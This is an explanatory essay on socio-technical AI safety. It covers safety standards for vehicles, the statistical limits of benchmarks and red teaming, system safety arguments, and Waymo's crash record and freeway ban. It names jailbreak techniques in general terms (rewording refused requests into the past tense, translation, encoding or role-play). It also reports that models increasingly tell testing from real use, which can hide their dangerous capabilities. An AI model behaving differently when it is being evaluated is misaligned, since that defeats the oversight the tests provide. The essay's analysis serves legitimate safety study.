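# Socio-technical safety of AI systems: how security, trust and liability fit alongside technical safety

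## What a technical safety assessment examines

Socio-technical safety is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) safety that considers the system together with the people who use it, the organisations that run it, the attackers who might target it and the laws that govern it. A technical safety assessment covers only the model, the software and the hardware, and its evidence comes from tests, benchmarks and failure analysis. Both kinds of assessment use a vocabulary that engineers developed for reactors, aircraft and cars long before language models became a safety concern.

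### Harm, hazard and risk

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) gives the example of a misread road sign. Suppose a car has a camera that reads signs and software that sets the speed to match. In fog, the software misreads a "slow down" sign, and the car keeps its speed into a bend where people are crossing. The harm is the injury to a pedestrian. The hazard is the state of the system that can lead to that injury, in this case a car going too fast because it has misread a sign. If the road is empty, the hazard passes without anyone being hurt.

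Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software misreads one road sign in 1,000 in fog, and that one misreading in 500 leads to an injury. The chance of an injury is then one in 500,000 for each sign the car passes in fog. An engineer can measure the misreading rate with a camera and a fog machine, but how often a misreading leads to an injury depends on the traffic, the layout of the road and whether the driver is watching.

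The car's makers also design it for particular operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. If they designed the sign reader for clear weather only, the foggy morning falls outside that domain, and somebody has to keep the car out of the fog. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that engineers have usually left this job to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A car without a driver has to do it alone, either by not setting off or by getting somewhere safe if the fog comes down during a trip.

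A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, according to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025). For the sign reader, the maker might claim that the car is safe on marked roads in clear weather, and support the claim with test drives, measured error rates and an analysis of what the car does when the camera fails.

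Safety standards differ in what they count as harm. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, limits harm to physical injury to people. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes the injury or death of animals and damage to property and the environment.

### Broken parts and inadequate designs

Vehicle engineers separate two kinds of technical fault, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for each.

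ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers malfunctions, which can be random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, or systematic faults, such as a programming error in every copy of the car. The manufacturer lists the hazards that malfunctions could cause and grades them from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could bring the car back under control. Koopman and Widen note that the last factor is awkward to apply when no person is driving. They also point out that the whole method assumes a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

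That assumption fails on the foggy morning, when the camera works and the software has no bug but the car is still dangerous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers this case, in which a system works as intended but the design is not good enough. The specification may be incomplete, so that the car cannot handle an unusual road sign nobody listed. Or the technology may have reached its limit, as when a sensor cannot see far enough ahead. Such a weakness can have no effect for years until the car meets a feature of the road that exposes it. The standard calls that feature a triggering condition. An example from ISO (2022) is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway.

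Weaknesses of this kind are especially common in machine learning, where engineers train a function on examples without writing down its rules. ISO's later *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers both inadequate outputs and ordinary faults in vehicles' AI components.

ISO 21448 covers driver misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. In one of its worked examples, a motorway assistant steers and controls the speed while the driver must watch the road, and a cabin camera checks that the driver is watching. A crash happens only if a sensing error sends the car along a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention and the camera fails to detect this. The accident model therefore includes the driver's inattention as a condition that the design ought to detect.

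ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. In its table matching the causes of hazardous events to standards, ISO lists attacks on a vehicle's security under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### Tests of AI models

Both vehicle standards start from a specified function, which a general-purpose language model often lacks. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose or context for these models, and that the companies deploying them rarely have enough access to the model and its training data to estimate how likely harm is. Without a list of hazards to work from, developers get much of their evidence by giving the model inputs and examining its outputs. They do this in four main ways.

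The simplest assessment is a benchmark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines benchmarks as standardised tests that compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. A safety benchmark for a language model is typically a list of harmful requests, and the score is the share the model complies with.

What does a perfect score prove? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked this out for AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p, and the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n prompts is

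(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174 prompts, at the 95% confidence level. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 for a model with a true rate of one in 10,000.

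Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless, and they can still detect more frequent failures. For a failure that happens once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to meet the same 5% standard. Rare failures are harder to detect, and for some kinds of harm they matter most.

Two discounts apply even to the common ones. Benchmark writers tend to produce prompts in families of near-copies. With ten prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within it, 520 prompts carry roughly the information of 274. The prompts are also unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. (They may still resemble real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists to check against.)

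Robustness tests check whether good behaviour survives a change in the input. A few stickers on a stop sign, for example, can fool an image classifier. To test a language model, the tester might take a request it refuses and put it into the past tense, translate it, encode it or place it in a role-play. Published attacks of all these kinds have worked, so a model can learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm behind it. A pass shows that the system resists the variations the testers tried, but how well it would resist others remains uncertain.

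In red teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. A success shows that the model can produce that output, but a failure may reflect either a safe model or a weak attack. Kaur gives a way to measure how much evidence a failure provides, using the attacks' success rates against an unsafe model and an acceptable one. Suppose a campaign of attacks would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The campaign then fails with probability 0.1 against the unsafe model and 0.9 against the acceptable one, so a failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the same campaign would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Hardly any laboratory reports how often its attacks succeed against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and without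 that number an outsider cannot weigh the result.

Tests for dangerous capabilities assess whether a model could help with something specific and grave, such as a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that they rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could manage using an ordinary web search. That comparison is needed to measure how much danger the model adds.

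All four methods are also informative only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish testing from use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

### The use of AI, and the widening of "safe"

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" extends the definition beyond the model to the other software it works with, the devices it runs on, the physical surroundings and the people nearby, such as a doctor who may or may not be able to spot a biased diagnosis. It also covers the institution, since a hospital may rely on a diagnostic tool because it is short of staff. No test can determine which risks are "unacceptable", so somebody has to decide which are acceptable, and to whom.

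Engineers call a system with this wider boundary a socio-technical system, meaning a technical system together with the people, organisations and rules that affect what it does. The term came from post-war research at the Tavistock Institute in London into why new machinery in British coal mines had brought disappointing results. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, traced much of the trouble to the way the machinery had broken up small, self-managing teams into large shifts with narrow tasks. The Tavistock group concluded that the equipment and the organisation of the work needed to be designed together.

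In the following years, system safety engineering grew up around American missile and aerospace programmes, and its practitioners reached a similar view by studying accidents. The field's best-known statement is *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who treats accidents as failures of control that can begin anywhere from a valve to a regulator. ISO 21448 lists the book in its bibliography, so the two traditions have been less separate than people sometimes imply when arguing about AI.

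The meaning of "safe" has also changed. Fearnley and Habli call the change "concept creep", psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of words about harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated aggression among children and now includes shunning a colleague at work. In safety science, a safe system was one without unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health meant mostly death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage. Researchers and governments have since added new kinds of harm, chiefly systemic injustice (biased hiring software, damage to democratic institutions) and threats to humanity's survival. They also now count milder harm to health, including low mood and emotional dependence on a chatbot.

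Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether this is progress. They think it helps that developers now have to specify which harms a safety case addresses. But they also cite an objection from John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for AI ethics, that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

That dispute is about which harms count, but the socio-technical argument is mainly about what causes them, so a person can accept it and still keep to the old, short list of harms. Anyone would count the broken leg of the pedestrian in the fog as a harm. Somebody may have tampered with the sign, or the driver may have stopped watching after a year in which the car never made a mistake. The manufacturer may have known about the fog problem and put off the repair because others would bear the cost of a crash. Tests of the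 camera and the software may miss causes like these.

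## The argument that safety depends on the whole system

Someone investigating the injury in the fog could stop at the camera or go on to consider the driver, the sign and the postponed repair. The argument for considering them all comes largely from Leveson, who studies accidents in software-controlled machinery. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, but the system's safety depends on how its components, including the people, affect one another where they operate.

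Engineers in this tradition call safety an emergent property. The term comes from the study of complex systems, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use it in an undramatic sense: safety is fairly simple to describe for a whole system and very hard to describe for its parts one at a time. A traffic jam is like this too, since no amount of information about one car would reveal it. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two classes.)

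The argument has three premises: accidents can happen even when no component has failed, an output that is harmless in one setting can do harm in another, and people and institutions change their behaviour in response to the system.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A system can be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flights remain safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

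Safety engineers worry more about the opposite case, a dangerous system made of good parts. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence that it was safe. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX in important ways, and pilots did not know about the differences. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. Both crashes began with a false sensor reading, so they are not pure examples of accidents in which every part worked. But they show that a component's record in one aircraft can prove little about another aircraft with different crews and training.

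Kroll and colleagues offer the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as a purer case. On the night of the accident, the plant delayed a safety test by many hours to keep supplying power to factories with end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising that the reactor was in a hazardous condition. Operators later insisted that they had followed the procedures. On this account, no single component failed. Engineers had made small, badly recorded changes to the control rods, and parts that behaved as their designers expected combined in a way nobody had foreseen.

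The Chernobyl reactor seems to have had an inadequate design, which is the kind of fault ISO 21448 covers for cars. An accident without a broken part is therefore not enough reason to look beyond the machinery. At Chernobyl there was a further reason, because a factory quota helped put an unprepared shift in charge of the test, and no inspection of the control rods would have revealed the quota's role.

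### The same output in different settings

In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring system played a part in false accusations of benefit fraud against more than 26,000 families. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. A wrong score does far more damage when the agency treats it as grounds for demanding money back than when an official must check it with the family before acting. Dobbe argues that if the designers had considered how a false accusation affects a household, they would have seen the need for a safety constraint, such as a proper way to dispute the decision.

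Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this point to testing generative AI in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), at a time when most safety evaluation looked only at what a model could produce. They proposed three layers of evaluation and illustrated them with misinformation. Capability evaluation, which they called "critical, but insufficient", measures how often the model states falsehoods. Human interaction evaluation examines whether people believe those falsehoods, which depends on who is reading and whether the application labels its output clearly. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on public knowledge and on trust in shared media, which depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

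*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety scores for AI advice on health and personal finance change when the evaluator knows about the user. The researchers wrote 48 questions based on Reddit posts, six for each of eight themes such as managing debt, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given.

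| Imaginary client | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, health | 5 | 4 |
| Medium vulnerability, finance | about the same as with the profile | about the same as without it |
| High vulnerability | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The two-point drop for the most vulnerable clients appeared in both subjects and for all three models.

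Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the model could adapt its advice when users mention their circumstances. The questions included one, three or five facts about the client. In one version, these were the facts that regular users of language models said they would be most likely to mention, and in the other, the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. The two lists were nearly the same. For the most vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who did not see the profile.

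The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Nobody compared the judge's scores with those of human experts, and nobody acted on the advice. The professionals also wrote the profiles with the harm from bad advice in mind, so the profiles themselves may explain some of the drop. Even so, the answers in the first study were identical and only the judge's information about the user differed, which shows that a single score for an "average user" can hide such a drop.

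### People and institutions respond to the system

Dobbe uses software that predicts where crimes will happen as an example of a system that changes its own surroundings. Engineers can adjust the software until its predictions pass a statistical fairness test. Officers then combine those predictions with their own habits and arrest more people in neighbourhoods that the police already patrol heavily. Those arrests enter the data for the next version, which relearns the bias that the engineers had removed, so a test of the model at release would miss the problem.

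Drivers adapt too. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car could not identify the lorry and that its design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, contrary to the manufacturer's guidance.

A response like this can cancel an engineering improvement. In the invented example of the foggy road, the car misread one sign in 1,000, and one misreading in 500 led to an injury. Suppose the maker improves the software so that it misreads one sign in 10,000. If drivers watch the road as carefully as before, injuries fall to a tenth of their previous level. But drivers who almost never see a mistake may stop watching. If one misreading in 50 then leads to an injury, the chance of an injury per sign is one in 500,000, the same as before the improvement. Tests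 of the camera would show a tenfold improvement in both cases.

How much people relax their checking varies between systems, so researchers have to measure it. Assessors who multiply a new error rate by an old estimate of how well people catch errors are assuming that people check as carefully as before.

### Three gaps with the same causes

So far the argument supports studying machines together with the people around them. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), written by specialists in engineering, medicine, philosophy and law, gives the best reason to include the law as well. It describes three gaps that open when a machine makes decisions independently of human control.

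The specification gap, also called the semantic gap, is the difference between what designers want and what they manage to write down. For example, they may want a car that drives sensibly through a city, but they cannot list everything it will meet there. The responsibility gap is a moral gap that arises when a person helped to cause an injury but lacked the kind of control that would make it fair to blame them. The liability gap arises when the law does not make the manufacturer, the operator or the user pay, so the victim bears the loss.

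Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the same causes:

- **Complex surroundings.** A city street holds many kinds of road user, and it keeps changing as new vehicles appear and people adapt to automated ones.
- **A complex system.** A learned classifier might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it might give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.
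- **The transfer of decisions from people to the machine.** Without a driver to take over, the specification has to cover every situation, including those in which the car has no completely safe option.

Machine learning lets engineers address the specification gap by supplying examples where they cannot write rules. The paper argues that this only moves the problem, because engineers must then show that the car has learned the right behaviour.

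All three gaps can appear in a single accident. Suppose a driverless delivery van hits someone on an unusual cargo bike. Because the designers had not thought of such a bike, the specification does not cover it, and it may be unfair to blame them. A remote supervisor may have had no time to act. If the victim can recover money only by proving that someone was careless, the claim may fail because nobody was.

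Engineering decisions can therefore affect blame and compensation. If the company keeps the van on a few well-mapped streets, the van is less useful, but the designers can specify its behaviour more fully and a court can more easily decide what they should have foreseen. If the company puts a supervisor on board, the victim has another person to sue, but the responsibility gap remains if the supervisor could not have intervened in time. Burton and colleagues base their argument on case studies of automated driving and a clinical advisory system, and it remains uncertain how often closing one gap closes another. Still, an engineer and a lawyer who worked on the van separately could each make the other's problem worse.

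### Are technical tests insufficient or meaningless?

Some people conclude from this that technical tests are not enough to establish safety. Others draw the stronger conclusion that such tests establish nothing about safety until someone specifies a context of use.

Hardly anyone in the field disputes that AI safety requires more than technical solutions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for technical research, calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI. Kroll and colleagues accept that good component tests are necessary.

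Bengio and colleagues report two findings relevant to this argument. In one study, language models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. In a separate medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The first finding is weaker evidence for the whole-system view than it first appears, because the errors were in the text the models produced and a better benchmark might have caught them.

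Dobbe (2025) makes the strong version of this argument in the policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Following Leveson, Dobbe holds that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Kroll and colleagues similarly describe claims that components are safe as "merely technical artifice" when made without a context of use.

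The argument has considerable merit as a point about the word "safe". A safety case always concerns a stated use, so a developer who calls a model safe without naming a use has made an incomplete claim. But the argument goes too far as a point about evidence, because a model's error rate can still put an upper limit on one kind of harm. If a car misreads one sign in 10,000, its misreadings cannot cause accidents more often than that, whatever the traffic and even if every driver is asleep. This limit holds only if the test conditions resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover accidents that happen without a misreading.

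A ceiling is most useful when the developer cannot know the context. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability in every application that uses it, whether a tutoring service or a customer helpline. Kempermann and colleagues allow for such cases by treating cyberattacks and similar threats as universal risks that need their own evaluations. Bengio and colleagues add that a few models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them. A developer can filter training data without knowing who the users will be, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

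An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, sets out this case for governing models directly and then argues against relying on it. The essay objects to safety cases that start with a model's capabilities and work forward to possible harms. It proposes starting with the harm and working back to whichever person, rule or component could best prevent it. It also notes that long conversations can weaken the effect of a chatbot's safety training, so a chatbot that refuses a request in a short test may not keep refusing in ordinary use.

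The point about long conversations is a good reason not to rely on refusals, but it does not apply to a model that never learned the dangerous material. Working back from the harm is useful even for weapons, since controls on the sale of reagents can stop an attack that a model has helped to plan. This approach may also identify the model as a place to intervene, and for some weapons it probably should. The more modest of the two conclusions allows for this and is better supported.

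### The International AI Safety Report and its critic

Dobbe wrote the 2025 brief in response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had produced that January. He mainly objected to two definitions in the report's glossary. The glossary defined a system as models combined with other components, such as interfaces and filters, which left out the user and the organisation. It defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe thought confused safety with the reliability of a model. The report mentioned system safety as an approach, but not in its executive summary.

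The 2026 edition addresses part of this. Its new glossary defines safety as "being unlikely to cause harm", so the definition no longer covers only outputs. The glossary also has an entry for the deployment environment, which includes the institutional context. Systemic risks are described as those that arise when AI changes human behaviour, organisations or society. The edition lists system safety analysis among more than a dozen methods of assessing risk. Its informal reviewers included Dobbe and Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*.

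The definition of a system has barely changed and still excludes people. The new definition of safety also has a gap, because it mentions only harm from malicious misuse or malfunction. The glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The safety definition therefore leaves out accidents in which everything works as intended and nobody means any harm, which researchers in Leveson's tradition have tried to explain for decades.

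Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered, and said they wanted to complement other assessments of those subjects. Readers who wanted a broader account of harm will be disappointed, though others may prefer the narrower scope because a broad approach has problems too.

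### How wide can the system be?

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses Hurricane Katrina to show why a narrow view of safety fails. After the levees broke in 2005, the authorities built a flood-control system for $14.5 billion. The essay argues that weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people. This is probably right. But an engineer can calculate how much water a levee will hold, and it is much less clear how to test whether public services are strong enough. If an assessment includes every relevant factor, it may no longer have a clear standard for deciding that a system is unsafe.

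Dobbe has a partial answer in Leveson's stricter definition of a hazard, which also underlies Leveson's hazard analysis. Under this definition, a state is a hazard only if it will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The assessor draws the system's boundary widely enough to include conditions that the designers can influence, and turns each hazard into a constraint on design or operation. Institutions take responsibility for conditions outside the designers' control. A levee engineer's specification would therefore include the maintenance schedule but not the storm.

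Organisations can also make some of their own behaviour testable. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on a numerical limit for how much failure they will tolerate, and delay new features when a service exceeds it. They can override the limit, but doing so has some negative consequences for them. Most safety work is harder to measure this way, because a company can count minutes of downtime far more easily than the people an AI system has harmed.

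The same paper acknowledges that little evidence supports many broader measures. For example, researchers have proposed several formats for documenting AI models and data, but have rarely checked whether the documents make anything safer. The paper also warns that people may wrongly assume a system is safe because it has passed a detailed whole-system analysis. Benchmarks can create the same false confidence, so widening an assessment does not remove the risk.

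Another worry is that "safety" will come to cover everything, since supporters of the whole-system view often add to the list of harms as well as the list of causes. Dobbe's brief discusses fossil fuels for data centres, inequality and billionaires' interference in elections before it defines system safety. One of its examples of a reliable but unsafe system is accurate facial recognition used to marginalise a group. A reader who limits safety to physical injury could condemn that use and still deny that it is a safety problem, but would find it much harder to deny that the 737 MAX crashes were one.

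Kroll and colleagues go further and write that a system that causes harm is unsafe at any level of performance. They use "safety" to mean eliminating losses that someone has defined beforehand, as distinct from risk management, which trades harms against benefits. Taken literally, without that definition, their claim would make every car and hospital unsafe. The list of losses matters a great deal under their definition, and they want the public to have a say in it.

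## Deciding what is safe enough: one risk figure or several constraints

People who agree on which losses count must still decide how much of each to accept. Cars kill people every year and hardly anyone proposes banning them, so zero harm is not a practical standard for driving. Developers of automated vehicles mostly aim instead for the absence of unreasonable risk and for fewer harms than a human driver would cause.

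### Unreasonable risk and the average driver

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". The definition contains no number, and ISO does not specify whose moral concepts are valid. Koopman and Widen report that, in practice, a manufacturer treats a car as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

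ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from separate hazards. Suppose a company accepts any hazard that causes less than one death per billion miles. A car with 40 hazards, each just under that limit, would pass every check and kill almost 40 people per billion miles. UL 4600 avoids this by basing the judgment on the car's overall risk, but it lets whoever writes the safety case decide how much is acceptable.

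The comparison with human drivers, which the industry calls positive risk balance, is easier to calculate. An analyst divides the automated cars' crashes per mile by the human rate, and a result below one counts as a pass. A German government ethics commission proposed this test in 2017 alongside restrictions such as a ban on using personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash. Koopman and Widen observe that the industry usually singles out the risk balance test and omits the restrictions.

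The result depends on which human drivers the analyst chooses for comparison. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver. Even a robotaxi as safe as the average driver could increase deaths by drawing passengers away from buses, which are far safer than cars.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, looks for a particular behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of losses. It has not historically used an overall balance of risk, so a car with an excellent record can still have a defect that requires a recall.

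### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose redefining safety so that a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint. A constraint is any limit that the people affected by the system require. They also redefine loss and risk.

| Term | Usual meaning | Koopman and Widen's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Injury to people; in UL 4600, also harm to animals, property and the environment | All of these, plus damage to the system itself and harmful side effects on society |
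| Risk | Probability of a harm combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to those affected |
| Acceptable | In UL 4600, good enough to achieve the overall risk set in the safety case | Meets all the safety constraints, as shown by a safety case |

The words "pattern of losses" matter most here. A robotaxi that stops in the road because its software can't handle a situation has avoided a crash, and the loss is small, a few minutes' delay. But San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Although none of them definitely hurt anyone, together they distracted crews who had emergencies to deal with. An assessor who scored each incident separately would have missed that.

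Constraints are also a practical shortcut. A car company cannot analyse every way its vehicles might disrupt a city, but it can program a car to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software calculates.

The list of constraints in this scheme can still include both older criteria, the absence of unreasonable risk and a positive risk balance. The disagreement is over whether a good overall figure is enough. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear, and a study showing that this prevents rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. They expect people to find the car unreasonable anyway, because it automates breaking the law.

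Koopman and Widen reject the idea that ISO's phrase about moral concepts already covers such cases. They argue that companies under pressure to comply cheaply will interpret a definition as narrowly as they can. That is probably true, but the same companies could also write a very short list of constraints.

### Half the deaths, twice the pedestrians

Their hardest example is a hypothetical in which automated cars halve total road deaths while pedestrian deaths double. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, 200 of them pedestrians.

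| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 | +200 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 | −700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |

(This can happen only if pedestrians are at most a quarter of the dead to begin with. Otherwise, twice their number would be more than half the old total.)

By total deaths, the automated cars are a huge success. A constraint that pedestrian deaths must not rise would keep them off the road.

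An analyst could keep a single figure by giving pedestrian deaths extra weight. If each one counts as much as w other deaths, human drivers score 800 + 200w and automated cars score 100 + 400w. The automated cars therefore have the lower, better score unless a pedestrian's death counts for more than 3.5 passengers' deaths, a weighting few people would defend. Using the constraint instead rules out the automated cars without having to choose a weight.

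This constraint can lead to more deaths overall. For example, a more cautious design might cut deaths evenly, to 140 pedestrians and 560 others a year. It would satisfy the constraint, but 700 people would die each year instead of 500. Anyone who prefers it has to explain why protecting pedestrians from an increase is worth 200 additional deaths a year.

### Waymo's crash record

Both views can be tested against the record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over that distance, this amounts to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers.

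For its own cars, the company used the crash reports it must file with NHTSA and counted every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. It calculated the human rate from police records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways, and adjusted for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It then raised the human rate because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and its cars' rate would still be about 74% lower.

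Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for some caution. But it publishes the data for others to check, and it first set out the methods in peer-reviewed papers.

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. On this evidence, pedestrians benefited even more than people in cars, and a constraint protecting pedestrians would not have kept Waymo off city streets.

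Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. The human rate covers all drivers, including drunk ones, so the comparison does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. It also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it does not include the delay if a stranded taxi holds up an ambulance.

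Before each software release, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough, using a safety case intended to show the absence of unreasonable risk. It does not present the comparison as proof that they are safe enough.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. In April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or had failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and planned software improvements.

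The problem recurred after the cars returned to the freeways. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one case, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101; *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November. Another car tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

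California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, but its cars kept running on city streets.

Such a targeted ban had only recently become possible. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When the robotaxi company Cruise had a series of disruptive incidents in 2023, officials had to negotiate with it to halve its fleet voluntarily. They can now restrict a company by road type, weather or time of day, and the company can ask them to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it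 has fixed the problem.

With the ban, a regulator was willing to act on repeated incursions before anybody was hurt. The ban is not evidence that Waymo's cars injure more people on freeways than human drivers do, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for that comparison. The number of incursions is also hard to interpret unless we know how often human drivers make the same mistake.

A single risk figure would probably not have revealed the problem, even if it had included freeways. The two freeway recalls describe 24 incidents. If, pessimistically, one in ten of these had injured someone, that would add two or three injury crashes to a record that has 841 fewer of them than human drivers would have had. The overall reduction would still round to 82%, but construction workers would bear most of the added risk.

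These mistakes are also more likely than human ones to cause correlated losses, meaning losses that tend to happen together, which Koopman and Widen include in their definition of risk. A human driver who misreads a row of cones usually does so alone, whereas Waymo's cars share software, and seven of them made a similar mistake in one day. A crash rate averaged over 271 million miles would not reveal such a cluster.

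### What an assessor needs to know

A statistician could calculate the 82% without knowing why the cars misread the cones or what a court would expect of a driver who saw them. Koopman's book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025), on AI that controls physical machines, covers the wider knowledge an assessor needs. In Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast interview about the book, Koopman lists chapters on safety engineering, security, machine learning and human factors, followed by a shorter treatment of negligence law. Koopman adds that a very large share of people in the field don't know one of these subjects, most often the law.

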